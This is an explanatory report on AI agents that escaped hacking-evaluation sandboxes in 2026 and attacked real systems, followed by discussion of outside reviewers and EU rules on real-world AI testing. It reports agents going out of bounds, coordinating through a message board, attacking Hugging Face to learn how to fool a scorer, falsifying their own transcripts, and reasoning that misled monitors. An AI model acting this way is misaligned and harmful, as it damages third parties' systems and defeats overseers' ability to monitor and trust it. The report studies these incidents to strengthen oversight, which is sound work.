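| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about a fifth of its runs, but most of the out-of-bounds actions were part of a sustained effort by one agent. An agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. The nine runs are therefore weaker evidence about the model than nine unconnected runs would be.

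AISI discovered the problem on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes, ended every run within an hour of the alert, and published an account on 4 August. The break-ins at Irregular took far longer to discover, in some cases months. But nobody had set up monitoring of the AISI evaluation itself, so the agents had three days before anyone noticed.

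The institute cautions that it saw a small number of events under very specific conditions and can't say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere. It also doesn't know when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people. It has found no resulting real-world harm, although Out-Law's *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents* quotes it as calling the episode "a serious security incident". In several cases, a person's vigilance rather than a technical barrier prevented the harm.

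AISI also accepts that its own choices contributed. It had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier, weaker models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough. It never told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it had not thought this necessary. Some runs also had faulty task instructions, which led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. The faulty instructions explain only part of the behaviour, since agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had everything they needed to solve the task properly.

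The timing suggests that evaluators need a faster way to warn each other. By Friday 24 July, Anthropic had identified its three incidents, including the one with Mythos 5, and had stopped its own hacking evaluations. The unsanctioned actions at AISI, mostly by Mythos 5, began the next day. Anthropic's July report lists Irregular and the affected organisations as the parties it told the following Monday, but not AISI. OpenAI's disclosure of the Hugging Face break-in had given AISI some public warning. Still, a developer that finds its model attacking real systems in one evaluator's test should tell every other evaluator using that model the same day, even if it has not yet worked out the cause.

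### Configuration error or willing models

One explanation for the Irregular incidents is that a supplier made a mistake. The Next Web calls them a problem in the "evaluation supply chain" rather than four separate failures by models, and Constantin treats them largely as a supplier management problem. Anthropic also leaned toward this explanation in July, when it thought the models had attacked real systems because they believed, perhaps reasonably, that everything they could reach was part of the simulation.

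The models may instead have been willing to act harmfully despite signs that the systems were real. Anthropic moved towards this view on 9 September, when it said it had made overly strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said it believed. It now attributes the behaviour to biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and to recklessness, a willingness to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm.

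The change is based on experiments with the original transcripts. Anthropic showed each piece of computer output from the incident, on its own, to separate copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in only about 1% of its actions. So Mythos 5 could recognise evidence of real systems, but rarely did so while it had a task to finish.

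Anthropic also replayed the run from the point where the model was about to commit to its harmful plan, and added signs that the internet was real. Mythos 5 then said more often that the target might be real (88% of replays, up from about 11%), but it went ahead in about 45% of replays with or without these signs. When told bluntly that the machine was on the public internet, it dropped its original plan, but in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

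The other models had different weaknesses. Opus 4.7 identified the company as real and acted on the assumption that it had permission. In replays, it continued to interact with the company's site about 69% of the time. Further evidence that the company was real barely changed this rate. A notice forbidding access cut it to about 23%, and an explicit instruction from the operator cut it to zero.

The research model had been the most encouraging case in July because it stopped by itself. But when Anthropic replayed that moment, the model backed off within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. In another experiment, Anthropic told the model it could end a broken task without penalty, and it always gave up within four turns of losing its target. How likely it was to attack depended heavily on whether it had an acceptable way to stop.

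Anthropic then ran new simulations of a hacking exercise that had no solution within the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1, both newer models. In simulated coding tasks, Mythos 5 tried to cross the sandbox boundary in 59% of runs, compared with 70% for the older Sonnet 4.6, 15% for Opus 5 and none for Mythos 5.1.

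These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the software that ran the simulations was trying to draw out bad behaviour. More seriously, in every run with a severely harmful action, the model correctly believed that at least some of what it was dealing with was fake, so it is unclear whether such actions are a sign of danger to real people.

AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* that, in their replications, Mythos 5 frequently attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. They found similar but less pronounced results in other companies' models. They recommend that evaluators treat harmful behaviour as important evidence even when a model has reasoned that it is in a simulation.

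Anthropic and AISI disagree over whether the newer models did better because of improved training or because they were more aware of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Anthropic has some evidence for training, since adding more exercises in good conduct reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. But that test was also a simulation, so it can't settle the question.

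Neither explanation is enough by itself. Anthropic believes that isolating the environments would have prevented all four Irregular incidents, which is good reason to fix the isolation first. But an open connection does not explain the differences between models at AISI. If the five other models had gone out of bounds as often as Mythos 5, they would have done so in about nine of their 44 runs, but they never did. Some of those models may have lacked the skill rather than the willingness. At Irregular, models from four developers broke into real systems, which also supports both explanations because the models shared an environment but not their training.

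Mythos 5 behaved similarly at an institute that had no connection with Irregular's mistake, so a developer could not solve the problem just by changing contractors. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that a test environment has to prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Developers also have to improve the model's behaviour, because an environment can be open for months without anyone noticing.

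### What Anthropic now asks of its partners

After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside organisations' hacking evaluations of its unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It also suspended its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. By 31 August, evaluations had resumed, and Anthropic had asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced hacking safeguards to commit to a set of practices that it says it also follows.

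The most important check is verifying isolation. By default, the test environment should have no outside connection except to the model, and the evaluator should confirm this before every evaluation. Before starting, the evaluator should also have the model try to escape, under close supervision and without internet access. These checks would very probably have exposed the open connection at Irregular, but they would not have prevented the AISI incident, where the connection was deliberate. If a test of an unreleased model needs internet access, Anthropic says it will work out with the evaluator whether they can reliably detect and stop an agent that goes out of bounds. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access each time.

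Evaluators should also confirm that each task is solvable. The research model started searching beyond its target only after the environment shut the target down, as it was set to do after 24 hours.

The instructions should set rules for what the model may and may not touch. A rule such as "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left the connection open. If the instructions instead say "You do not have internet access", an open connection makes them false and gives the model a reason to conclude that whatever it finds must be simulated. Models do not always follow such rules, however. When Anthropic inserted a reminder of the permitted scope immediately before a harmful action, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time, but it stopped only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier. The original run had almost 1,900 actions, so it would be unwise to rely on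 a rule that the model reads only once, at the beginning.

For this reason, the evaluator also needs live monitoring that can end a run. Anthropic suggests checking the model's reasoning as well as its actions and network traffic, but the reasoning can mislead a monitor. One Anthropic monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions because the model's reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half. The company's newer live monitors caught the behaviour reliably. A simple network rule that ends the run whenever the agent contacts an unlisted address would also be useful, because the model's reasoning cannot affect it.

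### Who checks the checks

Anthropic leaves most of this verification to its partners. In July it promised more rigorous assurance work with its vendors, but the practices it published in August include no audits and no consequences for partners that ignore them. It later described the practices as requirements that partners must meet before running unreleased models without safeguards against hacking. Anthropic can enforce these requirements by withholding the model, but it needs the test results before it can launch, so it has a reason not to check partners too closely. METR's initial eight-week agreement gives it wide access to transcripts and staff to investigate the four incidents, not to inspect future tests.

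The relationship is more awkward with a government evaluator, because the company sets conditions for the body examining it. The company can also choose not to submit a model. Jones (2026), in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*, reports that Anthropic released that model in September without giving it to AISI for testing, the first time it had bypassed the institute.

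Anthropic's practices also bind only its own partners. A contractor that works for four developers could have four sets of rules to follow, or could apply strict rules for one client and looser rules for the others. A shared minimum standard would be easier to inspect. It could start with the check that was missing at Irregular. Before each evaluation, the developer and the contractor would separately try to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox, and the run would begin only if both attempts failed.

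## Outside reviewers and what makes them independent

If a developer and its contractor both say they checked a sandbox, the people whose systems an agent could reach have no other evidence that it was checked. An outside reviewer, a person or body that the developer does not employ, can examine the evidence and report on it publicly. OpenAI describes outside testing as a protection against "self-confirmation", a company's tendency to find what it expected to find.

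Companies tend to call a reviewer independent as if the answer were a simple yes or no. It is easier to judge if one checks six things separately:

- Choice: a company that picks its reviewer can avoid a harsh one, and it may also be able to turn down individual members of the reviewer's staff.
- Payment: a reviewer that needs the fee has a reason to keep the company happy. Free computing power and the hope of future work can have a similar effect.
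- Scope: whoever sets the questions can leave out the most embarrassing ones.
- Access: a reviewer who sees only the records that the company selected may describe them accurately and still be wrong about what happened.
- Publication: a company that can redact or delay a report can weaken it, even if it can't change the conclusions.
- Withdrawal: a reviewer that could lose its access next month has to think about that when it decides what to write.

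A reviewer can do well on some of these and badly on others. METR, a nonprofit that assesses advanced AI models, takes no compensation for its risk assessments, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, had carried out no paid evaluations when it last updated its conflict-of-interest policy. However, its *Independence and Transparency Policy* discloses that 32% of its 2025 revenue came from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These donations were unrestricted, and the lab refuses money that would give a funder control over its findings, but the donors work for companies it might evaluate.

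### Review before, during and after a test

Outside reviewers have usually examined models shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a review could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The risk also depends as much on the company's monitoring and procedures as on the model. Apollo Research, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, has an interest in this argument because it wants to work inside AI companies. But OpenAI never meant to release the main model involved in the break-in, which supports the argument.

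A review before a live test would have to cover the test plan as well as the model. The reviewer could try the sandbox's network connection, ask which tasks may be impossible, and find out who can stop the run overnight. Faults found at this stage can be fixed before anyone is harmed.

To protect people during a test, a reviewer needs to see alerts as they arrive and have someone to call. A reviewer who reads the records a month later can only improve the next test. Even a reviewer on the premises may have no power to intervene. For example, the terms Transluce published for its work at OpenAI include no right to stop a run.

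The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR thinks reviewers investigating an incident should find out which models were involved, which safeguards were on, how the agents reasoned, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They should then look for the cause in the model's training and judge whether the planned repairs would remove it. To do this, they need to run the models themselves, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, but suggests that a narrower one could give the public basic facts sooner.

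### The investigation of the Hugging Face incident

METR agreed terms with OpenAI for a narrower investigation on 29 July 2026, eight days after OpenAI disclosed its role in the break-in. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) sets out those terms and the investigation's findings. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, worked under contract to METR. The three planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six after the company invited them back twice. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of OpenAI's models for free.

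The investigation covered the period from 26 June to 13 July and addressed seven questions. Six resembled questions METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, whether the hacking exercise itself had contributed to the agents' behaviour. That was worth asking, though the answer could also shift some of the blame from the model to the exercise. The agreement left out three of METR's other proposed questions: whether the behaviour was part of a broader pattern, whether the agents would have done something more harmful, and how training had produced the behaviour.

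The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, investigation and planned repairs, as well as the agents' continued break-in to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The period in scope included 27 June, when on-call staff let a suspicious run continue, but the questions were about the agents, not the staff.

The investigators could not run the research model that made up about 95% of the attacking agents. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it, and said that its own researchers could not use it either. The investigators also had to request records from OpenAI because they had no direct access to them. On their first two visits, they worked with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of intrusion. After they noted this limitation in a draft, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts, selected by a simple search for agents that had used a particular message board.

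They tested whether this larger set was complete by picking 100 random messages from the board and trying to find the agent that wrote each one. They estimated that the agents in their set had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. This kind of check partly substitutes for direct access, because a company that withheld a large share of the records would probably fail it.

OpenAI had the right to redact any non-public information except the general terms of the engagement. It limited the report to 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the private version, and removed some details of the research model's training and use. The investigators could tell readers whether a redaction mattered. They stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

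### What the investigation added

About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. They posted more than 70,000 messages and files. Among the agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% joined in. The problem therefore extended beyond a few unusual runs, and fixing only a handful of rogue agents would not have solved it.

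The investigators also changed the explanation for the attack. In July, according to The Decoder, OpenAI said the agents had broken into Hugging Face to steal the solutions to their hacking tasks. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents had worked out how to generate the flags for their tasks within hours of setting up the board. But the agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had got a flag in the wrong way, a check OpenAI had not actually set up. Hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

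The agents had also learned to falsify their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent appeared to run one command while really running another. One transcript shows a command that should have printed "REAL", but the output is "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found only small, obvious trials, but this is still a warning for future reviewers, who will usually rely on transcripts as their main evidence.

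### Whether such terms rule out independence

Critics of the arrangement argue that nobody should call it independent. Spelled out, their case runs:

1. OpenAI chose the investigators, limited the questions, supplied the evidence and could redact the report.
2. OpenAI also decides whether to invite the same people after the next incident.
3. Investigators who know this will soften what they write, even if they are honest.
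4. The company therefore gets the credit for an independent investigation without facing one.

The investigators concede part of the claim about softening. They wrote that they knew a critical report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions. They also changed some of the report's emphasis and tone after feedback from OpenAI. They still stand by their conclusions on the questions in scope.

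Wijk and colleagues also acknowledge a weakness that had little to do with OpenAI's powers. Many transcripts were far too long for three people to read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that about 5% of the attackers had also run on. These agents overlooked a large amount of data for an early chart and invented differences between two sets of transcripts. When one attacker submitted malicious code under a harmless-looking description, the analysis agent reported this without making clear that it was deceptive. Wijk and colleagues noticed no deliberate lies but are not confident that they would have caught one. Repeating part of the work with another company's model would have been a useful check, although OpenAI might have objected to sending its transcripts to a competitor.

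The critics are right that these terms fall well short of independence, and "outside investigation" would have been a more accurate name. But the six parts did not all fail equally. The report contains findings that were embarrassing for OpenAI, and its authors disclosed enough about the terms for readers to discount it where necessary. The scope was the weakest part, because the investigators were not allowed to ask whether OpenAI's staff responded properly or whether the repairs would work. The report is good evidence about what the agents did between 7 and 13 July, but it can't answer those two questions.

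### Embedded reviewers at Anthropic

An investigator who arrives after an incident has to reconstruct the company's work in a hurry. Embedded reviewers work inside the company for weeks or months, so they may notice a problem earlier. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving such reviewers ongoing access similar to an employee's. Their role would include verifying safety practices and reporting incidents.

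Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun to receive access to safety information the company doesn't publish. Anthropic argues that publishing some of this information would help attackers or competitors, so it lets outsiders see it and report their conclusions. It wants evaluators to have expertise and to hold no shares in the company. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto what they publish. Anthropic can still require narrow redactions, and its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish.

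METR's first assessment from this period shows how much redaction can matter even without a veto. METR was studying how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people for eleven weeks, and they held about fifteen interviews. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster.

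METR had the right to disclose this, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. This is some evidence that METR will publicly contradict a company it depends on for access. But readers who can't see the evidence have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's, which makes METR's own independence more important.

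Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too closely tied to Anthropic, it has too few staff, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would have to withdraw from an audit.

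The objection about staffing is the hardest to answer. Six people can't check by hand more than a tiny fraction of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic searched for incidents, but they can check how the company designed the search, repeat it on a sample and ask why a set of records was missing. Outside review can also uncover problems before the reviewer starts reading. Anthropic's staff came across the January break-in while collecting records for METR.

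### Embedded reviewers at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September to match Anthropic by giving outsiders "employee-level" access. Both companies have cited the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which AI companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, announced agreements for four organisations to work within agreed scopes. The organisations can publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

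NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that the programme appeared much more restrictive than Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of credible partners for work that nobody had forced OpenAI to allow, but thought the programme fell short of the promise.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months. The team will study whether models try to undermine the controls on them, and whether anyone would notice. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. If OpenAI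 refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal. This rule reduces the risk of publishing a mistake or a rumour, but it also gives OpenAI some control over evidence of what its staff were thinking, which was missing from its account of the Hugging Face incident.

METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests may have missed. METR will set its own priorities within that run. Outside testers have already found gaps in OpenAI's internal monitoring, and OpenAI has provisionally agreed to another METR assessment of that monitoring.

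Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of AI models, will help to monitor and debug training runs. This is mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It may well make the models safer, but the public should not count it as a check on OpenAI.

Transluce will assess how well OpenAI's internal evaluations detect problems such as deception. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* is the clearest account of any of these agreements, and states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can take disputes to the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's board, which will also get an unredacted copy of Transluce's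 report.

| What to check | METR and Redwood on the Hugging Face incident | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice | OpenAI invited them | Anthropic invited METR | OpenAI also approves individual staff |
| Payment | None, but free use of models | None, but free use of models | None, but free computing and equipment |
| Scope | Seven questions about a period of 18 days | In the first assessment, the effect of AI on Anthropic's research | Selected internal evaluations |
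| Access | Records on request, but not the main model | Similar to an employee's | A handful of models and selected records, for six weeks |
| Publication | OpenAI could redact non-public information | No veto, but Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence | OpenAI can request redactions, and Transluce can publish nothing on internal-only models |
| Withdrawal | Each return visit needed an invitation | At Anthropic's discretion, according to Gyges | OpenAI decides on any further access |

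The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction for live testing. The main model in the Hugging Face break-in was internal-only. Under the same terms, a reviewer who had noticed its repeated escapes in June could have told OpenAI and its board committee, but could not have published the results to warn Hugging Face or anyone else. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in hiding how an unreleased model works, but not in hiding that the model attacks other people's computers. A better clause would let reviewers publish findings about a danger to third parties without describing the model.

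### Bank examiners and air accident investigators

Amodei compared embedded reviewers to bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees. The comparison fits the daily work, but not the question of who can end the arrangement. U.S. law lets federal examiners look into all of a national bank's affairs and question its officers under oath, and the bank can't send them away because it disliked their last report.

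Banks pay for this supervision through compulsory fees, which suggests that payment does little damage to independence when the payer can't withhold it. Examiners publish less than METR because their reports on individual banks are normally confidential. They can manage without publicity because their agency can order a bank to change its conduct. METR can't order Anthropic to do anything, so most of its power comes from publishing, and each redaction weakens it more than it would weaken an examiner.

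Air accident investigators are a closer model for what should happen after an incident. The US National Transportation Safety Board decides what to investigate, and it can enter crash sites, inspect records and subpoena evidence. Airlines and manufacturers lend it experts because they know the aircraft best, but the board writes and publishes the conclusions. It can't force airlines to follow its recommendations.

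With powers like these, an investigator of the Hugging Face incident could have questioned the on-call staff about 27 June and followed the agents into OpenAI's own systems after 13 July. The investigator could also have written a harsh report without worrying about being invited back. That worry affected how METR and Redwood drafted their report, and only a right of access that does not depend on the company can remove it.

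Legal powers don't guarantee that a regulator will use them well. The Federal Reserve's own review of Silicon Valley Bank's failure in 2023 concluded that its supervisors had identified weaknesses beforehand but did not make the bank fix them quickly enough. Voluntary reviewers can also start sooner. METR was inside OpenAI within days of the disclosure, while a new agency would take years to set up. It makes sense to use the voluntary arrangements in the meantime and to record what companies refuse, because a legislature will need to know which powers the reviewers lacked.

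### The Paris Call

Governments have so far made only limited promises about outside testing. On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

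The words "where appropriate" leave open who decides. If the developer does, a company could sign the declaration and then judge outside testing inappropriate for a research prototype without breaking its promise. A company would be most tempted to do this with a model like the OpenAI prototype. Google and Meta, two of the four developers in the Irregular incidents, did not sign the declaration, and neither did the United States or China.

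The declaration is still slightly useful, because a signatory that keeps all outsiders away from a dangerous test can now expect reporters and governments to ask why. It would be much more useful if the signatories named the kinds of test that always need an outside reviewer, starting with hacking evaluations that run with reduced safeguards.

### Expertise, secrets and speed

Developers could object that outsiders don't understand their systems well enough. Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's head of policy, makes the milder point in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access. At OpenAI, the outside investigators relied on conversations with nine company researchers to understand the data. But they also worked out the agents' motive and detected the falsified records, which takes considerable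 expertise. Their main shortages were time and people. Air accident investigators deal with the same problem by borrowing the manufacturer's engineers while keeping control of the findings.

The objection about secrets is stronger, because a small nonprofit that knows the secrets of several rival developers is an attractive target. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys for public models in March, and in May tried and failed to reach internal data through a part of its systems that it had exposed by mistake. METR believes that nobody obtained sensitive information, but treats both incidents as near misses.

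Reviewers can reduce this risk without giving up access. METR (2026) describes confidentiality rules with six levels of secrecy. Only the researchers directly involved with unreleased models have information about them, and they refer to the models by code names. At Anthropic and OpenAI, embedded reviewers also work on site with company equipment, so that less data leaves the building. Keeping outsiders away would not make the secrets safe, since OpenAI's own agents read the company's stored secrets in July.

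Even when a company has good reason to redact a training method, secrecy is a poor reason to redact a conclusion about danger, because a reviewer can usually write "the agents could reach the internet" without explaining how the company trained them. If a flaw is still open, the reviewer can delay publication for a few weeks so that engineers can fix it before attackers read about it, as long as the agreement sets a date after which the reviewer may publish.

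Whether review slows urgent work depends on when it happens. Nobody should wait for an outsider before stopping an agent that is inside another company's servers. Once the agent has stopped, investigators can work alongside the engineers, as they did at OpenAI, where they thanked staff for finding time during an unusually busy period. Review causes more delay when a test can't start until a reviewer has checked it. For a hacking evaluation, an outsider might need a day to try the sandbox's connections and read the plan, which is much shorter than the weeks for which both OpenAI and Anthropic paused work after their agents broke out.

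The same requirement would be excessive for a chatbot company that constantly runs small A/B tests. Reviewing every new greeting would occupy reviewers who could be examining agents with internet access. A reviewer could instead approve the company's procedure, inspect a random sample of tests each quarter, and review in advance only those that could seriously hurt someone.

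## Laws that require permission before a live test

Developers usually choose whether to let outsiders review a live test. For some tests, however, the law requires a public authority's permission. Legal systems take one of four approaches:

- Prior approval: the test is illegal until an authority agrees to it. California treats driverless cars this way.
- Supervised trial: a company applies to join a scheme in which a regulator advises it and follows the test. The regulator sometimes relaxes its rules for participants.
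- Notification: the company must tell an authority what it is doing but need not wait for an answer. Arizona, for example, lets a company run cars without a driver once it has filed a written statement that they meet the state's requirements.
- No permission: the company can start whenever it likes, although general laws on matters such as privacy, fraud and computer crime still apply.

### The EU's exemption for testing

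The European Union's AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development done before an AI system or model goes on the market or into service. A developer can therefore train a model and try it out in a laboratory without asking permission. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which sets out the Act as the EU amended it in July, shows that this exemption still does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

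The EU AI Act's term "testing in real-world conditions" covers less than live testing does. According to the definition in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 60*, it is a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory or simulation, to gather data and check that the system meets the Act's requirements. A company that tries two chatbot personalities on its users wants to know which one they prefer, not whether either complies with the Act. The designers of a hacking evaluation believe it takes place in a simulation, though they may be wrong. Both kinds of test arguably fall outside the definition, even though both can affect real people.

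A test that meets the Act's definition needs permission only if the system is "high-risk". High-risk systems include systems for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring, exam grading, policing and judging whether someone can repay a loan, and systems in certain regulated products, such as medical devices.

A separate exemption covers systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research. A university that built persuasive bots only to study persuasion, as the Zurich researchers did on Reddit, could try to rely on it.

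### Getting permission under Article 60

Article 60 sets the rules for testing high-risk systems outside a regulatory sandbox. They apply from 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *AI Act including real-world testing and conformity assessment provisions*. The applicant is the "provider", usually the company that developed the system and plans to offer it under its own name. The provider can test alone or with future customers at any time before launch.

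The provider must submit a test plan to the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act, in the country where the test will take place. The plan must describe the aims and methods of the test, where and for how long it will run, which people it will involve, and how the provider will monitor it. The provider must also register the test in an EU database and either be established in the EU or have a legal representative there. The public can normally see the database entry only if the provider agrees.

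If the authority does not answer within 30 days, the provider can treat the test as approved, unless national law rules out tacit approval. This protects companies from indefinite delay, but it also lets a test begin before any official has read the plan. Where the authority is overworked, the provider may in practice only have to notify it and wait a month. The authority can still inspect without warning and stop the test later, but this does little to prevent harm early in the test.

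The test may last only as long as necessary, and at most six months. The provider can extend it by another six months if it notifies the authority beforehand and explains why. Suitably qualified people must oversee the test.

Consent under the Act is much closer to consent for medical research than to accepting terms of service. Before joining, each person must learn the purpose and expected length of the test, any inconvenience it may cause, and how to ask for a decision to be reversed. They must agree freely and receive a copy of their dated consent. They can leave at any time without giving a reason, and ask the provider to delete their data. The police can test without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible, but the test must then have no negative effect on the people involved.

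These rights belong to the "subjects" of a test, meaning the people who take part in it. Someone who lives with a loan applicant and loses their home because of the AI's decision is not a subject. A stranger who receives an email from an AI agent is presumably not one either.

Article 60 also requires that people can effectively reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions. If a trial system wrongly rejects a loan application, the bank can approve it a week later, but by then the applicant may have lost the house they wanted to buy. A cautious bank would have an employee review each refusal before sending it. Read strictly, the requirement rules out testing any high-risk system whose actions take effect before anyone can intervene.

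Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 76*, an authority that learns of a serious incident, or has other reason to think the conditions for the test are not met, can suspend or end the test in its country or order changes to it. It must give reasons and explain how the provider can challenge the decision. Where appropriate, it must also share those reasons with authorities in other countries where the system has been tested.

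### Regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised legal scheme, not an isolated computing environment. Under the AI Act's definition, quoted in EP Think Tank's *AI regulatory sandboxes* (2026), a company can develop and test an innovative system for a limited time, following a plan agreed with an authority. Some of this work may take place in real-world conditions.

A company applies to join the sandbox and should get an answer within three months. If the authority accepts it, the two agree on a sandbox plan. They must specifically agree on the terms and safeguards for any real-world testing, so an authority's failure to respond should not count as permission to test. At the end, the authority writes an exit report, which the company can use as evidence that its system complies with the Act.

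The main legal benefit is that a company will not be fined for breaching the AI Act if it keeps to the plan and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. It must still pay for any damage it causes. The Act also allows some reuse of personal data to develop systems in the public interest, such as tools for detecting disease. The data must stay in a protected environment, and processing it must not lead to decisions about the people it describes.

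Completing a sandbox does not give permission to sell the system, according to the European Commission's detailed rules of 10 November 2026, whose introduction appears in Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026). Authorities and certifiers should take the exit report into account and speed up their checks where reasonable, but they still have to do them.

Article 76 could weaken the protection of people in a sandbox test by letting authorities waive the six-month limit and the duty to protect people who are vulnerable because of age or disability. The authority must still agree on safeguards for health, safety and fundamental rights, so vulnerable people should have some protection, but how much depends on what the authority negotiates.

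Sandboxes may also attract fewer companies than their designers hope. Taylor Wessing, a law firm, warned before the July amendments that taking part can be very complex and challenging for providers. EU countries are trying to simplify sandboxes, including those for products other than AI. The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026) reported on 4 December that member states had agreed on common principles, which allow temporary exemptions from some rules and call for little paperwork. The Commission had proposed the principles in September. Divissenko's *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (2026) argued that the proposal, though non-binding, was a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up.

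### What the Digital Omnibus changed

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended Article 60, which had covered only the uses listed in Annex III. Article 60 now also covers AI in products such as medical devices, whose own testing rules continue to apply.

Cars and aircraft come under separate EU legislation, and the Omnibus added *Article 60a* for them. Each country may decide whether to allow real-world tests under it. A country that does must adopt a framework, notify the Commission before using it, and require a test plan that the company and the authority agree on. The framework must include most of Article 60's conditions, such as consent, but not the condition that decisions be reversible. That condition would have made road tests impossible, because a car's decision to brake too late cannot be reversed.

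The Omnibus also gave countries another year, until 2 August 2027, to open at least one AI sandbox. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the most powerful models, may now open its own sandbox for systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. ChatGPT seems to qualify. But the Office does not have to open one, and if it did, small and medium-sized companies would have priority.

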